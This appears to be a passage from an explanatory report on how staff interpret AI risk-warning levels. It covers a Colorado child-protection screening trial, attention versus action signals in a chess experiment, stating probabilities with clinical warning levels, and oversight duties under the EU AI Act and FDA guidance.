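Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) tested a tool that showed a probability with each level. From November 2020 to March 2022, they ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of the reports.

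The tool was a statistical model much like the one in Allegheny County, with the same scale from 1 to 20, but a corner of the screen also showed the predicted probability of foster care. This was less than 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. A score of 15 therefore meant less than a third of the risk of a 20, although someone who assumed that risk rose in proportion to the score would expect three-quarters.

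The trial covered 4,681 children and randomized by household whether the team could see both the score and the probability or neither. Using the tool was optional, but teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then compared the children's hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit that can be a sign of maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the tool (p = 0.046). These children also had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068).

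These results are promising but tentative. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, and a simple count of separate visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). They also found no significant change in how often children were reported again or entered foster care, though the trial was too small to detect most plausible changes in foster care.

The teams using the score did not investigate more children overall, or more of the children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate later suffered somewhat less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had probably become better at recognising who was safe. An auditor who checked only whether investigations rose with the score would have concluded that the teams were ignoring it.

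Teams with the tool were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", in their meeting notes. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history, which left the teams more time to consider what had changed.

Before the trial, the social workers practised with examples in which the score alone would mislead them. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse whatever the score, even if the child has no history, but should not investigate a new complaint that doesn't legally amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk. This suggests that the score's meaning had not drifted much in 17 months, at least among supervisors, but the researchers learned this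 from conversations, not a survey of the teams.

The trial can't isolate the effect of showing the probability, because the control group saw neither the probability nor the score. Isolating it would take a third group that saw only the score. The social workers also seem to have discussed only the score in their meetings, so showing the probability doesn't ensure that people will talk about it. They did know that risk rises unevenly along the scale, and they may have learned this from the display.

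### Feedback on outcomes

A hospital could also tell nurses what happened to the patients the warnings were about. In the laboratory experiments, most students learned from feedback how often their alarm was right, but the feedback did not always improve their decisions.

A monthly hospital-wide summary, such as "of 550 amber patients, 60 deteriorated", would be more reliable than a nurse's own few cases. It should include patients whose warnings nobody followed up and show how many patients received early treatment. The laboratory results don't show whether such summaries would work on a ward, where the outcome may come days after the warning.

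### Asking for attention or naming an action

A warning can draw the operator's attention to a case, with or without recommending an action. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* summarises an experiment that compared the two approaches in chess. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, and 36 of the players held master titles. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked such moments as important without recommending a move (an attention signal). The players also played games with no help.

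Both signals were better than no help. Action signals improved the marked move most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. Attention signals improved the marked move less, but players also played better afterwards. Attention signals alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players benefited less from them.

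The researchers therefore recommend attention signals for experienced people with time to think, and action signals when speed matters or the user has little experience. An extreme action signal in air traffic control is an airport alarm that calls out "Go Around!" to stop a landing. On a ward, red might be used to tell staff what to do, and amber to get their attention.

Chess suits action signals better than a ward does, though. The chess tool's moves were highly accurate, whereas only about one amber warning in nine was right in the example with 10,000 cases, so an amber warning that named a treatment would usually be wrong. The instruction "Repeat the measurements within the hour" avoids this problem because it names an action but leaves the diagnosis to the nurse. It also gives amber its own response, distinct from those for the other grades.

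### What should the system state with a level?

A level needs a definition, a probability, a reason and a suggested action. An invented amber warning might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | Higher risk than usual of deteriorating within 24 hours |
| Probability | About 11 in 100 amber patients deteriorate, compared with 2 in 100 of all patients |
| Reason | Breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since this morning; no blood results yet |
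| Suggested action | Repeat the measurements within the hour |

The comparison with all patients shows how high the relative risk is. The reason lets a nurse check whether the warning fits the patient, and it shows that the model had no blood results.

The probability is the easiest part to get wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) argue that medical AI should not report only the most likely category, because this can understate the risk even when that category is correct. Their main imaging example uses BI-RADS, the standard categories for breast scans. Category 3, "probably benign", covers findings with a cancer risk of no more than about 2%, and category 4A covers risks above 2% and up to 10%.

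Suppose a model calculates a 70% chance that an expert radiologist would choose category 3 for a scan, and a 30% chance of 4A. Suppose also that 1% of findings in category 3 are cancer, and 6% of those in 4A. The risk for this patient is then:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%

Of 1,000 patients with such a scan, about 700 would belong in category 3, with 7 cancers among them, and 300 in category 4A, with 18. A system that reported only "probably benign" would be giving the most likely category, but the patient's risk of cancer would be about 2.5%, above that category's limit of 2%. The risk would stay above 2% until the model gave category 3 a probability of 80%.

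Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors. The first is reporting only one category, which leaves out how likely the others are. The second is applying the risk of patients who really belong in category 3 ("probably benign") to a patient whom the model has only placed there. A hospital can correct the second error by measuring the observed rate of cancer among patients the model labels "probably benign". But that rate is an average, so it doesn't distinguish a patient who is 95% likely to belong in the category from one who is 55% likely.

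A stated probability can also be wrong for a particular site. If the developers built the model where nine in ten of these scans belonged in category 3, and a clinic uses it where only six in ten do, the 70% probability of category 3 should be 28%. For the same scan, the most likely category becomes 4A and the cancer risk rises to 4.6%. Developers should therefore state which population a probability describes.

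All these figures are hypothetical, and Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that small errors in the assumed cancer rates could eliminate the margin above 2%. The calculation also assumes that every patient in a category has the same risk, whatever else the scan shows. Their argument is mathematical, so it doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions when they see probabilities. They recommend testing whether users can distinguish the probability of a category from the risk of the outcome. For example, a doctor might well read "probably benign, 70%" as a 30% chance of cancer.

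More text also takes longer to read, which matters most for a red warning, when a nurse may have only seconds. In the child-protection trial, the tool did not significantly change how long teams discussed a case, but they had minutes for each one. A hospital could show only the level, the probability and the action, and put the rest behind a link. Judging by the readers of the climate reports, most people won't open the link, so anything staff must know during an emergency has to be on the first screen or in their training.

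### Rewriting the definition

When operators depart from a definition and get better results, the definition should change. The Colorado teams may be an example. Grimon and Mills estimated the results if the county had forced the teams to investigate children with high scores, and concluded that the teams' own judgement, with the tool's help, probably did better. This is an estimate because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide, but it supports defining a high score as a long-term risk to weigh against the present complaint, rather than as an order to investigate.

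Agreement among operators is not enough to justify a new definition, because they may all have missed the same rare events, as the Danish nurses who treated a score of 3 as normal probably had. A hospital should check outcomes for everyone given a rating before it adopts the staff's interpretation of that rating. Spain had these outcome figures for women at the lowest risk level when it abolished that level.

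Redefinition also causes problems. Staff who learned the old meaning may keep using it, as the avalanche users did when they saw a new description next to the familiar word "Considerable". Colleagues on the same shift may interpret amber differently for a while, and response rates from before the change can't be compared with those from after it. If a hospital changes a definition every month, nurses may stop trying to keep up.

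It is usually better to introduce small changes together on an announced date, but to correct dangerous faults at once. If a level's meaning changes a great deal, renaming it may prevent more confusion than it causes. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin point to a ten-stage industrial standard for alarms, which includes monitoring, managing changes and auditing the result. A hospital could follow a similar cycle and ask its nurses, before each change and a few months afterwards, what amber means.

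### What the law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act (EUR-Lex, 2024) address how people interpret the outputs of high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems, and write their instructions, so that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard it when necessary. Article 26 requires those organisations to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

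These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If regulators treated a new threshold as a significant change, this exemption would give developers a reason to keep an outdated one.

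The amendments also weaken a related training duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Commission can also limit parts of Articles 13 and 14 for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

None of the three articles requires a probability for each level, or a test of how staff interpret the levels once the system is in use. Article 26 requires monitoring, but only of the system's operation. A hospital could therefore start with excellent instructions and well-trained staff, and still meet its duties while the meaning of amber drifted over the next two years.

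American guidance has a similar gap. The FDA's non-binding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Software for clinicians can fall outside this regulation if, among other conditions, its developers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, development and test results in plain language, flag any missing patient data, and avoid information overload. But the condition concerns what developers intend, and it includes no check on what clinicians later take a warning level to mean.

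The 2022 version of the guidance ruled out this exemption for software that produces a risk score. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the new version drops that rule. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce its device rules for some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it will still regulate a version that predicts them for the next 24 hours, so many hospital warnings about deterioration will remain regulated. The agency's reason is that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. For the same reason, a nurse has to know what a red warning means before it appears.
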